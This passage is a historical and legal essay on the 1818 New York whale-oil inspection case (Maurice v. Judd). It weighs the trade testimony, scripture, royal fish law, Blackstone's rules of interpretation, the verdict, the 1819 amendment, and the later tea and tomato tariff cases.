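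A price list is harder to interpret, because it separates goods that sell at different prices. Separate lines for whale oil and fish oil would give Judd's lawyers only weak evidence that the merchant thought of them as different things. A grocer who lists "russets" separately from "apples" because he charges more for them still thinks russets are apples. A heading for fish oil with whale oil listed under it would support the broad sense much more strongly, since the heading would be false if whale oil were not fish oil.

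Later American tax law suggests that a separate entry for whale oil does not prove that the other entries exclude it. Dallinger (1942), in *Wickersham v. United States*, quotes a 1934 federal tax on whale oil "except sperm oil", on fish oil except cod oil and two liver oils, and on "marine animal oil". Congress listed whale oil by name even though "marine animal oil" would also cover it, and drafters often name something twice to make sure the law covers it. The separate entries for whale oil and fish oil therefore give Judd little support.

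The exceptions in the 1934 tax are better evidence of what "fish oil" meant than the entries are, because a rule only needs an exception for something it would otherwise cover. Congress exempted cod oil from the tax on fish oil because cod oil would otherwise have counted as fish oil, and exempted sperm oil from the tax on whale oil for the same reason. If an 1818 price list had offered "fish oil, except whale", it would therefore have helped Maurice, although it seems at first to help Judd.

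The narrow sense of "fish oil" also changed over time. In *Wells v. United States*, a customs case of 1899, a government witness testified that the phrase included any oil derived from whole fish or their parts. The customs appraisers had found that oils made from parts of fish, other than cod oil, were known as "fish oil". Oil from cod livers had been the most typical fish oil in 1818, but by 1899 cod oil had its own name. We would expect this if "fish oil" tends to mean whatever is left once the better-known oils have their own names.

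The importer's side did not cross-examine the witness in *Wells*, and the court had no other evidence on the point. If Maurice's lawyers had also been unopposed, Lee's account of the trade would have been the only one. The New York jury heard accounts from both sides, which made its task harder but gave it a truer picture of how merchants spoke.

### From the animal to the oil

General Bogardus, one of Judd's lawyers, argued that even if a whale is a fish, it does not follow that whale oil is fish oil.

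He was right about the logic. The inference looks safe because it often works. A trout is a fish, for example, and trout soup is fish soup. But wheat is a grass, and a gardener who asks for grass seed does not mean wheat. A child is an animal in the zoologist's sense, and a children's hospital is not an animal hospital. In both cases the first statement is true, but the compound term does not cover the thing in question.

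The inference fails because the parts of a compound name don't determine its meaning alone. Olive oil comes from olives, lamp oil goes into lamps, and baby oil goes on babies. Speakers have to learn the connection in each case. A compound in regular use can also become the name of a particular product, which may cover less than its parts suggest. "Grass seed" has become the name of what people sow on lawns, and "fish oil" could have narrowed in the same way.

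A compound can also cover more than its parts suggest. Violinists long played on catgut strings, which were made from sheep intestines. A law requiring inspection of catgut would apply to those strings, and a maker could not avoid it by having an anatomist testify that a sheep is not a cat. Similarly, whalemen called the pilot whale a "blackfish", a name that Anderson notes is still in use, and sold its oil as blackfish oil. A merchant who insisted that no whale oil was fish oil would have had trouble explaining that name.

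Bogardus's argument therefore weakened the testimony of his own side's main witness, because whale oil can be fish oil even if a whale is not a fish. Lawyers often offer a second defence in case the first fails, and doing so is not dishonest.

The argument equally weakened Maurice's evidence that ordinary people called whales fish. Reeves's evidence about a whaleman's talk, for example, concerns the name of the animal. It supports the broad sense of "fish oil" only if merchants named the oil after the whaleman's word for the animal. They may have done so, since they got the oil from his ship, but that needs evidence. Lee's and Lorillard's papers were more useful to Maurice because they concerned oil.

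### What was in the casks

If practical men used "fish oil" in two senses, the condition of the oil might show which sense suited an inspection law. People made the two kinds of oil differently, so the oils were in different conditions when they left their makers.

Whalemen boiled blubber over a brick furnace on the ship's deck. Water boils at a much lower temperature than oil, so a pot kept hot for long enough loses its water. The crew skimmed off the crisp scraps of skin and flesh, burned them as fuel for the next batch, and let the oil cool before they filled the casks. Properly boiled whale oil therefore contained little water when it went into the hold.

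Fishermen made liver oil with much less trouble. They left cod livers in an open barrel in the sun until warmth and decay broke down the tissue and the oil floated to the top, then ladled it off. The process did not remove the water, which stayed at the bottom with blood and bits of liver. A careless or hurried man could easily scoop up some water with the oil.

Judd's side could use this difference. If the harm to be prevented was dirt and water left over from manufacture, liver oil was the obvious source, and a legislature might sensibly have ordered inspection of liver oil alone. The merchants' narrow sense of "fish oil" would then fit the act's purpose quite well.

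But witnesses also testified to fraud, and a dishonest dealer can add water to any oil after it is made, so the price of the oil matters more than how it was manufactured. If sperm oil sells for twice as much as liver oil, each gallon of water passed off as sperm oil earns the dealer twice as much. A law against deliberate watering would therefore have at least as much reason to cover expensive oil as cheap oil, provided that dealers really did water the expensive oil.

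Whale oil could also pick up water by accident on the voyage home. Melville explains in *Moby-Dick* that the crew of a sperm whaler regularly hosed down the casks in the hold with sea water to keep the wood swollen and the joints tight. A cask with a bad joint might still let water in, and it could spend months in the wet hold before anyone in New York bought it.

None of this shows how often whale oil arrived with water in it. The best evidence would have been a count of opened casks, noting the type of oil and amount of water in each, by someone who earned nothing from the result. Maurice could open casks, but he collected the fees. The tanners could testify to what they had found in the casks they bought, but if Anderson is right that they seldom bought whale oil, most of those casks would have held oil that Judd's witnesses already agreed was fish oil.

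## Scripture, old law and schoolbooks as evidence of ordinary usage

The practical witnesses disagreed about "fish oil", so the lawyers also turned to books. Sampson used the Bible and English law to support calling a whale a fish, and both sides read to the jury from the same popular natural history.

A book can be good evidence of how people use a word even if its author knows little about the animal it names. After Mitchill's concession, Maurice's lawyers hardly needed books to prove that people called whales fish. The books were more useful for showing that the usage was respectable, shared by educated writers as well as fishermen. But respectable writers can all make the same mistake, and legislators who knew both senses of "fish" could have used either one in the act.

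### Genesis and Jonah

In the King James Bible, the translation most New Yorkers knew, God makes the water animals and the birds on the fifth day and the land animals on the sixth. Ritvo notes in *All the Fish of the Sea* that this division into creatures of sea, air and earth still influenced naturalists as well as the public.

Mitchill and Sampson argued over two verses about the fifth day of creation. In Genesis 1:20, God orders the waters to bring forth "the moving creature that hath life". In verse 21, God creates "great whales, and every living creature that moveth". Mitchill took whales to be a separate creation from fish because verse 21 names them separately, but Sampson rejected this reading.

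The Hebrew gives Mitchill a little support. Elsewhere in the chapter, the verb for "created" in Genesis 1:21 describes only the making of heaven and earth and of human beings. But in verse 21 it applies to all the water animals and the birds, not just the whales. Naming the whales separately also proves little, because a writer can name one member of a group before the whole group, as in "the captain and everyone aboard."

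Even if Genesis describes whales as created separately from fish, that would not have helped Mitchill much. He testified that a whale is "no more a fish than a man", and his zoology put whales in the same class as cattle. But in Genesis, God creates whales with the other sea animals, a day before cattle.

A later verse, Genesis 1:26, would have supported Sampson better. It is the first to use the word "fish", and in it God gives humans dominion over the fish of the sea, the fowl of the air and the cattle. Whales seem to count as fish here, because nothing else on the list lives in the sea. But the list may name only typical animals, since wolves, for example, are not usually called cattle.

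The Hebrew word translated as "great whales" is *tanninim*, which means something like sea monsters or serpents. The King James translators used "dragon" for the same word elsewhere, and "serpent" for the creature Aaron's rod turns into in Exodus. The revisers of 1885 changed "great whales" to "great sea-monsters". The verse may therefore not mention whales, although Mitchill and Sampson argued about their place in it.

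The story of Jonah raises a similar problem. In the Book of Jonah, "a great fish" swallows the prophet, and the Hebrew word is *dag*, the ordinary word for a fish. In the King James translation of Matthew 12:40, Jesus says that Jonah was in "the whale's belly". The Greek word there is *kētos*, which could mean a whale or any other huge sea creature, including the monster that Perseus kills in Greek myth. Jewish translators had already used *kētos* for Jonah's fish when they translated the Hebrew scriptures into Greek. So the original texts don't clearly call a whale a fish, and English readers got that idea from a translator's choice of "whale".

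The passage is still evidence of English usage, even though this makes it useless as evidence about whales. A New Yorker who heard both passages in church would learn that one animal was both a great fish and a whale. If he found nothing odd in that, he was using "fish" in the broad sense.

The English of the King James Bible was two centuries old by 1818, however, and churchgoers knew that some of its words had changed meaning. The "meat offering" in Leviticus consists of flour and oil, because "meat" once meant food of any kind. An 1818 law for the inspection of meat would not have applied to flour, even if the legislators knew Leviticus well.

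The new grouping of whales with mammals conflicted with the division of animals into those of sea, air and earth, which many readers took from Genesis. Marcus (2018), in *Whales on trial*, overstates the conflict by writing that the grouping contradicted Genesis itself. Genesis contains no category of mammals and no statement that a whale is a fish, and Mitchill himself appealed to it.

### Royal fish

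Sampson's legal argument relied on the English doctrine of "royal fish", under which whales and sturgeon caught near the coast or found stranded belong to the Crown. Many American lawyers learned English law from William Blackstone's *Commentaries* (1765–69), which describes the doctrine.

The older *Prerogativa Regis*, a medieval statement of the king's rights, gives him "Whales and great Sturgeons taken in the Sea or elsewhere within the Realm". HM Coastguard's *From precious metals to motorbikes* dates the rule to 1322, in the reign of Edward II, and adds that porpoises and dolphins came under it later. The official text marks the date as uncertain. The provision doesn't contain the word "fish", and it was lawyers who named the doctrine "royal fish".

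The doctrine still stands, although Parliament repealed some words of the provision in 1894 while keeping the reference to whales and sturgeon. According to HM Coastguard, royal fish in England, Wales and Northern Ireland include all whales, porpoises, dolphins and sturgeons, and an official called the Receiver of Wreck handles them for the Crown. In Scotland the right covers only whales more than 25 feet long, a modern version of an old test of whether a cart drawn by six oxen could pull the animal ashore. Government advice to fishermen, *Protection of common sturgeon*, still tells anyone who catches a live sturgeon to contact the Receiver.

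The Coastguard's modern practice supports part of Sampson's case, because it shows that a legal category can include whales and dolphins under the name "fish" without making any claim about their anatomy. People claimed stranded whales as royal fish because the animals were valuable, and having lungs did not change their value.

But "royal fish" may be weak evidence of what "fish" means on its own. The phrase labels a short list that excludes cod and herring, so Bogardus's objection about "fish oil" applies to it too.

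The doctrine also fits badly with Anthon's opening appeal to common usage. "Royal fish" is a learned term, though from law rather than natural history, and probably few New Yorkers ever needed it. It is better evidence of how legislators understood the word "fish", since those who had studied law would have seen whales called fish and might not have thought it strange to use the word that way in a statute.

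### Goldsmith and the encyclopedias

Oliver Goldsmith, the Irish poet and novelist, published *An History of the Earth, and Animated Nature* in 1774. He compiled it largely from other writers and made some mistakes, such as claiming that cows shed their horns. But the book was popular, so it is much better evidence of how people talked about animals than of what animals are actually like.

Goldsmith knew that whales have lungs and warm blood and produce milk. He still classed them as one of three large groups of fishes, alongside the cartilaginous and bony fishes, and he defended calling them fish.

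Both sides read his work to the jury. Judd's lawyers could use his list of features, which matched much of Mitchill's testimony, and Maurice's lawyers could use his conclusion.

Goldsmith helped Maurice more than the Bible did. A lawyer for Judd could dismiss Jonah's fish as the language of people who had never looked inside a whale, but he couldn't say that of Goldsmith, who listed the whale's internal organs and still called it a fish.

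Goldsmith also helped Judd. He defended calling whales fish because he knew that some naturalists had rejected the name, and from 1774 anyone who read his book could know it too.

Rees's *Cyclopaedia*, a British reference work whose last volumes were still coming out in 1818, described whaling as a "fishery". This is weaker evidence than Goldsmith's, because people also spoke of seal and pearl fisheries. The word referred to the work of going out in boats to take something from the water, and using it didn't necessarily mean that the speaker considered the catch a fish.

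The term "whale fishery" may still have influenced how people thought about whales. An article in the cheap *Penny Cyclopaedia*, which Patell quotes in his response to Burnett, said the term helped keep alive the notion that whales are fish. If that is right, some people called whales fish partly because they had heard of the whale fishery, so the two usages are not independent evidence.

### What New Yorkers saw, and what the papers made of it

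Some New Yorkers had seen at least part of a whale. Burnett told Najafi that two public collections in the city held pieces of whale skeleton in 1818. He also found that a musical group, the Pandean Minstrels, played nightly on Broadway beneath the jaw of a right whale from Long Island. The jaw was hung with six-foot curtains of baleen, the plates that whales like this use to strain their food.

It is hard to know what the audience concluded from this, because a jaw full of baleen resembles neither a typical fish's jaw nor a typical land mammal's. Thomas Bender, a historian of New York who also responded to Burnett, thinks that the people who saw a fish at the trial trusted their eyes and saw no need for theory or for features they could not see. He compares them with the customers whom the showman P. T. Barnum later invited to judge whether his "feejee mermaid" was real. The comparison fits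 anyone who judged a whale by its outline. But looking could also lead people to Mitchill's answer, and in 1820 he directed them to a whale's eyelids for that reason.

Ritvo observes that the views of the ordinary citizens who crowded the galleries are the hardest to recover, and that Burnett infers them from popular books and displays of whale remains. The displays are risky evidence of ordinary usage, because a showman selling tickets has reason to present a whale as a monster, whatever he and his customers ordinarily call it.

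Princeton University Press quotes a review by Alexander Nazaryan, who concludes from the book that most Americans assumed a whale was a fish and were surprised that anyone could debate it. Mitchill's concession supports the first claim. The second is harder to establish, and readers of Goldsmith were probably not very surprised.

Ordinary speakers also had few words to choose from. "Mammal" was new and slightly improper. Burnett told Najafi that people of the time heard the word for "breast" in it and that some disliked sorting God's creatures by such intimate details. Mitchill, in his letter of 1820, wrote of "mammiferous beings". Someone who didn't use such terms had "beast", "bird" and "fish", and the writer in the New-Hampshire Gazette chose "fish" by ruling out the other two. A person choosing from so few words may mean only that the others fit worse.

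The newspapers treated the trial as a comedy. Burnett told Najafi that they wrote about little else for three days, and that jokes and rude poems about the case circulated for years. The Baltimore Patriot, in a report reprinted by the Headliners Foundation, described a crowded court, joked that the whale had nearly lost his throne as "King of Fishes", and punned on the name of Captain Fish, who had testified that whales were not fish. It also announced that Sampson was about to publish an account of the trial, so the writer may have got his information from the winning side.

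The wide coverage is weaker evidence of usage than it looks, because editors copied from one another. The Patriot's report calls the inspection law a statute of "our State", so a New Yorker must have written it. Cow Hampshire shows that the New-Hampshire Gazette credited its paragraph to a New York paper. Reprints in distant towns show that editors expected readers to enjoy the story, but not how people there used the word "fish".

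The Gazette ends its paragraph with a motto from Ollapod, a comic apothecary in a popular play, to the effect that rhubarb is rhubarb whatever you call it. The Gazette meant this as an argument against the naturalists, but Mitchill could also have used it, since calling a whale a fish doesn't change the whale.

### Ishmael's old-fashioned ground

Herman Melville published *Moby-Dick* in 1851, more than thirty years after the trial. Burnett is confident that Melville knew the whole story of the case, though he never mentions it in the novel.

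Melville's narrator, Ishmael, takes "the good old fashioned ground that a whale is a fish" and calls on Jonah to support him. He cites Linnaeus's reasons for separating whales from fish and puts them to two whaling friends. Both find the reasons insufficient, and one hints that they are humbug. Ishmael still accepts Linnaeus's point that whales, unlike other fish, have lungs and warm blood. Patell reads Ishmael as siding with the whalemen against the naturalists without rejecting science altogether.

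Ishmael's definition of a whale, "a spouting fish with a horizontal tail", covers nearly the same animals as a zoologist's would. The tail rules out sharks, and Ishmael excludes manatees and dugongs because they do not spout. He and Mitchill would have disagreed only about which larger group whales belong to.

A judge in Melville's *Moby-Dick* also calls a whale a fish. He hears an English lawsuit over a whale that one crew had harpooned and lost and another had caught. Whalemen called a whale a "loose-fish" if no crew had a hold on it, and the judge awards the animal to the second crew because it was "a Loose-Fish at the time of the final capture". He still calls it "the fish" when deciding who owns the harpoons. Melville could expect readers to understand this usage without a zoological explanation.

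But Ishmael calls his position old-fashioned and says he is "waiving all argument", which he would not need to do if everyone agreed with him. Melville also drew heavily on the *Penny Cyclopaedia*, which attributed the belief that whales are fish to "the vulgar" and to some of the earlier zoologists. In 1851 readers could still recognise the older usage, but they could also find it treated as a mistake in a cheap reference book.

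## The judge's charge, the verdict and the amended law

The witnesses and the books had given the jurors several meanings of "fish oil". To help them choose, the lawyers read them rules from *Of the Nature of Laws in General*, a chapter of Blackstone's *Commentaries*. Blackstone wrote that a reader of an unclear law should work out what the lawmakers intended from five outward signs: the words, the context, the subject matter, the consequences, and the reason for the law. The later signs matter mainly when the words are doubtful.

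### Blackstone's rules applied to fish oil

Blackstone's rule is to take words in their usual sense. He mentions a law that forbade laymen to lay hands on a priest. Judges applied it to a man who had hurt a priest with a weapon, because people understood "lay hands on" to include such an attack even if the attacker's hands never touched the priest.

This rule favours Maurice if the word to interpret is "fish", because Mitchill had conceded that most English speakers call a whale a fish. It is less useful for "fish oil", because most people never bought oil by the cask and so may not have used the phrase in any settled way.

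Blackstone then makes an exception for technical terms, which take the meaning they have among people learned in the relevant art, trade or science. His example is the law that settled the English crown on Princess Sophia and the Protestant "heirs of her body". A lawyer is needed to determine exactly which relatives that phrase covers.

Judd needed this exception, but it mentions trade as well as science, and traders and zoologists did not agree about whales. Zoologists had little need for the phrase "fish oil". If it was a technical term, it was a term of the people who bought and sold the oil, and they were evenly divided.

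Mitchill also made it harder to believe that the legislature had used "fish" as a zoologist would. He testified that whales are not fish and that "nobody pretends to the contrary nowadays except politicians and lawyers", as quoted by the Historical Society of the New York Courts. He probably meant this as an insult, but politicians had passed the act and lawyers would interpret it, so their use of the word mattered most.

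The next sign is the context, which includes the rest of the act. English lawyers traditionally gave an act's title little weight, so Maurice could play down "fish oils" in the title and rely on "any oil" in the penalty clause. But he could not ignore the title completely, because "any oil" on its own would also cover linseed oil.

The list of places with an inspector gave Judd a better argument from context. Whaling ships landed their oil at Sag Harbor, near the eastern end of Long Island, but the act provided no inspector there. Legislators who had whale oil in mind might be expected to include a whaling port. However, the act was for the benefit of buyers, so it makes sense that oil would be inspected in the cities where people bought it. The list included Albany and Troy, which are far up the Hudson, where nobody landed cod.

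Blackstone's example of interpreting a law by its subject matter is a medieval statute that forbade churchmen to buy "provisions" at Rome. The statute was about the pope's power over the English church, so "provisions" meant papal appointments to church posts, not food. The New York act was about oil for sale in casks, which is a reason to prefer the oil trade's language to that of zoology. But Gideon Lee and Captain Fish disagreed even though both spoke the language of the oil trade.

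The rule about consequences allows a reader to depart from the usual sense of a word if that sense would produce an absurd result. Blackstone describes a law of Bologna that severely punished anyone who drew blood in the streets. After a long debate, its interpreters decided that it did not apply to a surgeon who had opened the vein of a man who collapsed in the street. The lawyers in New York relied heavily on this kind of argument.

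Blackstone thought the best guide to doubtful words in a law was the reason for the law. He repeated an ancient puzzle about a law that gave a ship to whoever stayed aboard when the others abandoned it in a storm. A passenger stayed because he was too ill to leave, and the ship came safely into port. The words of the law gave him the ship, but its purpose was to reward people for trying to save ships, and he had done nothing to save this one.

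The trade disagreed about what the words meant, and the court lacked the evidence to apply the rule that Blackstone trusted most. That rule would help Maurice if whale oil was often sold with water in it, and Judd if it was not, but nobody had counted the watered casks.

### Orangutans, oysters and a general's plume

Anthon, the lawyer who warned of an orangutan at the polls, was appealing to consequences: if courts had to give every word in a statute its zoological meaning, they would reach results that no legislature wanted.

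The general point is sound, but the orangutan is a poor example of it. Naturalists placed the orangutan near humans and the whale near the cow, without concluding that a whale is a cow. A court could follow Mitchill in every detail and still refuse to treat an orangutan as a man, because the two only share a larger group.

Bogardus replied with cases where the popular meaning causes the trouble. He suggested that if "fish" covers everything ordinary people call fish, an inspector of fish could seize oysters. This was a fair use of Mitchill's concession about crabs and clams. A law for inspecting salted fish in barrels would work badly if the inspector could also stop an oyster seller.

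But the oyster example does little to weaken Maurice's reading of this act, even if the same reading could be absurd in another law. Nobody was filling casks with oyster oil, so an inspector of fish oil could accept the broadest popular sense of "fish" without affecting oyster sellers.

Bogardus also imagined an inspector of feathers who stopped a general to examine his plume. This example is better than the oysters because everyone agrees that a plume is made of feathers. If the inspector still has no business with it, then a law can leave out some of the things that its words normally cover, and an act about fish oil might leave out whale oil even if whale oil is fish oil.

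The reason for leaving the general alone doesn't help Judd. A legislature would order the inspection of feathers to protect people who buy them, for example to stuff a mattress, and the general needs no inspection because he isn't selling his hat. But Judd's oil was in casks, and he had bought it from someone. On that comparison, his three casks are like a sack of feathers at a market, which the inspector is supposed to examine.

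### A penalty or a remedy

The lawyers also disagreed about how broadly to read the act. The defence called it a penal law, because it imposed a penalty, and asked for a narrow reading. Courts read penal laws narrowly to avoid punishing people for something the law never clearly forbade. Maurice's side called it a remedial law, because it was meant to remedy cheating, and asked for a broad reading so that cheats could not easily get around it.

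Both descriptions are accurate. Blackstone had noticed that most laws against fraud also punish someone. He proposed reading such a law narrowly when a court uses it to fine the offender, and broadly when a court uses it to cancel the dishonest sale. Maurice was seeking a $75 penalty from Judd rather than trying to cancel a sale, so under Blackstone's test the law should be read narrowly, which favours Judd.

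One of Blackstone's examples of a narrow reading also involves an animal category. In the early 1740s, Parliament made it a capital crime to steal "sheep, or other cattle". The judges thought "other cattle" too vague for a capital charge, so they applied the act only to sheep. The same principle of narrow reading applies to a $25 penalty, though a New York court had less reason to be so careful about one.

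This suit also fits awkwardly with the usual idea of a remedial law, which protects a buyer from a dishonest seller. Judd was the buyer, and nobody claimed that he had cheated the seller. The best explanation for penalising him is that he was a dealer. If dealers could buy uninspected oil from one another, bad casks could pass through several hands before a tanner or a householder opened one. Penalising the buyer makes sense as a way to stop this, but it also punished people who had deceived nobody, which is one reason to read penal laws narrowly.

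Judd also had a reasonable complaint about notice. Blackstone insists in *Of the Nature of Laws in General* that lawmakers must publish a law as publicly and clearly as they can. He criticizes the Roman emperor Caligula, who reportedly had his laws written in tiny letters and hung on high pillars to trap people. A merchant who understood "fish oil" to mean liver oil could read the New York act carefully and conclude in good faith that his sperm oil was exempt.

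Blackstone adds, however, that once lawmakers have properly published a law, people must find out what it requires, and ignorance is no excuse. Judd could also have avoided the risk by paying his half of the inspection fees, which was 30 cents. That would have been worthwhile even if he saw only a small chance that the act covered his oil.

This reply would justify too much, because it would let an inspector collect fees on anything a nervous dealer thought the law might cover, and the vaguer the law, the more he would collect. A legislature that wants to charge people for inspection should have to specify which goods the charge covers.

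### Sharpe and Lee

Peter Sharpe had chaired the committee responsible for the act, and Gideon Lee, the tanner, had drafted it. The court did not let either man say what he had intended it to cover.

Blackstone does tell readers to look for the lawmakers' intention, but in signs that anyone can examine. He writes that a resolution "confined in the breast of the legislator" can never properly be a law. Judd could have read the act before he bought his oil, but he could not have known what Lee had in mind. The members who voted for Lee's draft could not have known either, and some of them may have taken "fish oil" in the narrow sense.

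The rule against hearing what a chairman intended is a good one, but applied too widely it would also exclude evidence of what people complained to him about. Sharpe was well placed to know what complaints about oil had reached the committee. If tanners had brought him samples of foul whale oil, that would have been evidence of the mischief, whatever he privately meant by "fish".

Counsel told the jury about Lee's intention anyway. The jurors could probably have guessed it, since Lee wanted the law and counted whale oil as fish oil. Even so, this was worse than letting Lee testify, because the opposing lawyers couldn't cross-examine counsel. Lee would have been under oath, and they could have asked him whether he had ever explained his intention to the legislature.

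### The charge and the verdict

Judd had admitted the purchase, so he owed the penalties if the act covered his oil. Riker left the jurors to decide whether it did, and he told them that doubt could count in Judd's favour.

A modern judge would usually decide what a statute means and ask a jury only about disputed facts. What a trade means by a phrase is a question of fact, so the judge could reasonably ask the jurors which witnesses they believed. It is less clear that they should also have decided whether the act should be read with the trade's meaning, the public's or Mitchill's. The lawyers had read them Blackstone's rules for interpreting statutes, but those rules conflict, and a judge has more practice in weighing them.

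The judge's instruction about doubt gave Judd a real chance. His lawyers only had to leave the jurors unsure, not prove that a whale is not a fish or even that "fish oil" always excluded whale oil. Seven experienced men on each side would seem to be enough to create doubt, and a juror who was certain about the animal could still have been unsure about the oil. But the judge only told the jurors that doubt could favour Judd, so a juror may have felt free to decide for Maurice on a slight preference.

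The jury deliberated for about fifteen minutes and found for Maurice. It was New Year's Eve, which may have shortened the discussion, but the quick verdict suggests that the jurors largely agreed on the result.

The verdict reveals little about why the jurors agreed, since they gave no reasons and did not need to share one. One juror may have thought that a whale is a fish and that nothing else mattered. Another may have believed everything Mitchill said about lungs and milk, but trusted Lee about the language of the oil trade. A juror could also have relied on "any oil" in the penalty clause, or decided that people who buy oil deserve to know whether it has water in it.

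The verdict is therefore better evidence of whether the jurors thought Mitchill's classification decided the statute's meaning than of what they believed about whales. A juror who believed that the act used "fish" in the zoologists' sense, and that the title limited the act to fish oils, would normally have found for Judd. Some jurors may have thought Mitchill was wrong about whales, but others may have agreed with him and thought his classification irrelevant to the act, so the verdict does not show that the jurors had false beliefs about the animal.

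Newspapers reported the verdict as a ruling that whales are fish. The Baltimore Patriot printed its report under the heading "A WHALE IS A FISH", and the Headliners Foundation still introduces the article by saying that a New York court had answered the question "in the affirmative". The court had actually decided that Judd owed money under the inspection act. Even if every juror had believed that whales were fish, the verdict would have been evidence only of what the jurors believed.

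Historians can also read too much into the verdict. In *All the Fish of the Sea*, Ritvo writes that the experience of men who had worked on whaleboats proved more compelling than the expertise of naturalists. But the two whalemen at the trial contradicted each other, so the jurors could not simply have preferred whalemen to Mitchill. Ritvo adds that, in Burnett's view, commercial interests had even more influence. Those interests explain why the two sides fought so hard over three casks, but the jurors deliberated in private for fifteen minutes and left no evidence of whether commercial interests influenced them.

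### The act of 5 February 1819

Judd asked for a new trial. By then the legislature was considering a new fish oil bill, and the Historical Society of the New York Courts reports that Riker knew about the bill and put off his decision. On 5 February 1819, thirty-six days after the verdict, the legislature limited inspection to "liver oil, commonly called fish oil".

The new act exempted whale oil by sorting oils according to the organ they came from, not by adopting Mitchill's classification. It also left out oil pressed from the flesh of a herring, which everyone agrees is a fish. This wording let the legislators settle the dispute over whale oil without deciding what a whale is, and they could have used it in 1818.

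Riker thought the new act implicitly confirmed that the old one had covered whale oil. This is a natural inference, since people do not usually bother to remove something from a law unless it was there to begin with, and the dealers had lobbied hard to have whale oil removed.

But the dealers would have done the same if the jury had been mistaken and the legislature of 1818 had meant only liver oil. After the verdict, every dealer in whale oil faced a $25 penalty for each uninspected cask, and waiting for the courts to correct the mistake could have been slow and expensive. The quickest solution was a new act with clearer wording. We should expect a narrower law whether the jury was right or wrong, so the amendment is very weak evidence for either view.

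The English law on stealing sheep shows why this kind of inference is risky. After the judges limited it to sheep, Parliament passed a second act in the next session that extended the crime to bulls, cows, oxen and several other named animals. On Riker's reasoning, this confirmed that "other cattle" in the first act did not include cows. It is at least as likely that the members thought cows were obviously cattle and were annoyed with the judges. The new list also included lambs. The first act had presumably covered them already, since a lamb is a young sheep, and Parliament named them to prevent another argument.

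The legislature that narrowed the act in 1819 also had some different members from the one that passed it, because New Yorkers elected a new Assembly, the lower house, every year. The legislators could change the law for the future, but they had no special knowledge of what their predecessors had meant by "fish oil".

The wording of the new act is better evidence than its passage, and it favours Judd. We write "X, commonly called Y" when Y is another name for X, as in "sodium chloride, commonly called salt", but not when Y is a broader category, as in "trout, commonly called fish". The act's use of the phrase for liver oil therefore suggests that "fish oil" was the common name for that oil in particular. Usage is unlikely to have changed much in ten months, so if this was true in February 1819, it was probably true when the legislature passed the first act.

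This evidence is also imperfect, because the whale oil dealers wanted people to believe that "fish oil" meant liver oil, and the bill they had lobbied for may have reflected their argument. Even if the phrase was accurate, New Yorkers could also have used "fish oil" for oil from any sea animal, as Lee did. The amendment at least shows that legislators were willing to describe the narrow sense as the common one, which is hard to reconcile with Riker's confidence that they had confirmed the broad one.

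It is also odd that Riker waited for the new act, because Judd had bought his oil under the law of 1818 and the question was whether he had broken that law. Blackstone condemns laws that punish people for things that were innocent when they did them, because nobody can obey a rule that does not yet exist. What Riker did was less serious, since he used the new act only to interpret the old one. But he interpreted Judd's duty using words that Judd could not have read when he bought the casks, and he treated the new act as a reason to make Judd pay even though it exempted oil like his.

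Riker could have refused a new trial on the simpler ground that the evidence allowed reasonable jurors to decide either way. A judge does not have to agree with a verdict to let it stand, and seven men with experience of the business had supported this one. Refusing on that ground would have left open whether the legislature of 1818 had meant to include whale oil, a question the new act does not settle.

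Riker refused the motion, so the verdict stood. Maurice then gave up the post because he no longer thought it worth having. He could still have charged for every cask of liver oil, so he had presumably been counting on whale oil for much of his income.

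## Later courts on tea, tomatoes and bees

Other American courts have since had to interpret statutes containing a word with one meaning in science and another in a market, a kitchen or the statute itself. Judges, unlike jurors, have to give reasons, so their opinions show much more than the New York verdict about how to choose between meanings.

### Cheap black tea

In June 1819 the ship *Ontario* landed two hundred chests of black tea in New York. The importer, T. H. Smith, declared it to customs as bohea, which the tariff act of 1816 taxed at 12 cents a pound, compared with 25 cents for "Souchong and other black" teas. The chests went on to Boston, where the customs collector opened them, decided they held a better tea called congo, and seized them. In *Two Hundred Chests of Tea* (1824), Justice Joseph Story of the US Supreme Court ordered the collector to return the chests.

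The court had three meanings of "bohea" to choose from. The government's lawyers said it was a single unmixed tea with its own name in China, and cited Rees's *Cyclopaedia* among other works. In the scientific classifications cited to the court, it covered every black tea. American merchants used it for whatever black tea was cheapest, which was usually a blend of old or poor leaves.

Story chose the merchants' meaning. Congress wanted revenue, he wrote, so it classed goods by their trade names, and it "did not suppose our merchants to be naturalists, or geologists, or botanists". The scientific meaning would also have made the act absurd, because if every black tea were bohea, the higher rate on other black teas would never apply.

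The prices supported Smith. He had bought the tea in China at the bohea price and sold it in New York for 31 to 36.5 cents a pound, when congo sold for 48. Passing off congo as bohea would have saved him 13 cents a pound in duty but lowered his selling price by 11.5 to 17 cents, so he had little or nothing to gain.

Experienced witnesses from Boston swore that the tea was pure congo, and equally experienced witnesses from New York swore that it was common bohea. Story believed both groups. He thought the Boston men were describing the leaves and the New Yorkers were reporting the name used in the market.

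The same approach reconciles Mitchill with the whaleman James Reeves, since Mitchill described a whale's organs and Reeves how whalemen talked. But it does not reconcile Captain Fish with Gideon Lee, who disagreed about the trade's own phrase.

Story also thought it unfair to punish Smith, who entered the trade after 1815, when New York importers already called this kind of tea bohea. Smith followed a settled usage and could not have foreseen the seizure. Judd had a weaker excuse because, although he also followed a usage of his trade, seven men with experience of the business could have told him that others used the phrase differently.

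### Tomatoes at dinner

The Tariff Act of 1883 put a 10 percent duty on vegetables and let fruit in free. The Nix family imported tomatoes from the West Indies in the spring of 1886, paid the duty under protest, and sued Edward Hedden, the collector of the port of New York, to get it back.

At the trial, the Nixes' lawyer read from dictionaries that a fruit is the part of a plant that contains the seed. Hedden's lawyer replied with the entries for pea, eggplant, cucumber, squash and pepper, which also contain seeds. The Nixes' lawyer answered with the entries for potato, turnip and cabbage, among others.

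The only witnesses in *Nix v. Hedden* were two men who had sold fruit and vegetables for thirty years. They testified that neither "fruit" nor "vegetables" had a special meaning in their trade. Justice Horace Gray, ruling against the Nixes in the US Supreme Court in 1893, therefore gave the words their ordinary meaning, which judges are supposed to know without hearing evidence. He agreed that a tomato is botanically the fruit of a vine, as are cucumbers, beans and peas. But he wrote that people who sell and eat them call them vegetables, because they grow in kitchen gardens and are usually served with the main part of dinner and not as dessert.

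Gray relied on ordinary speech in the tomato case because the dealers had said that the words had no special meaning in their trade. Smithsonian Magazine's *Tomatoes Have Legally Been Vegetables Since 1893* summarises the winning argument differently, saying that tomatoes were vegetables "for the purposes of trade and commerce", which makes the decision sound like the one about tea.

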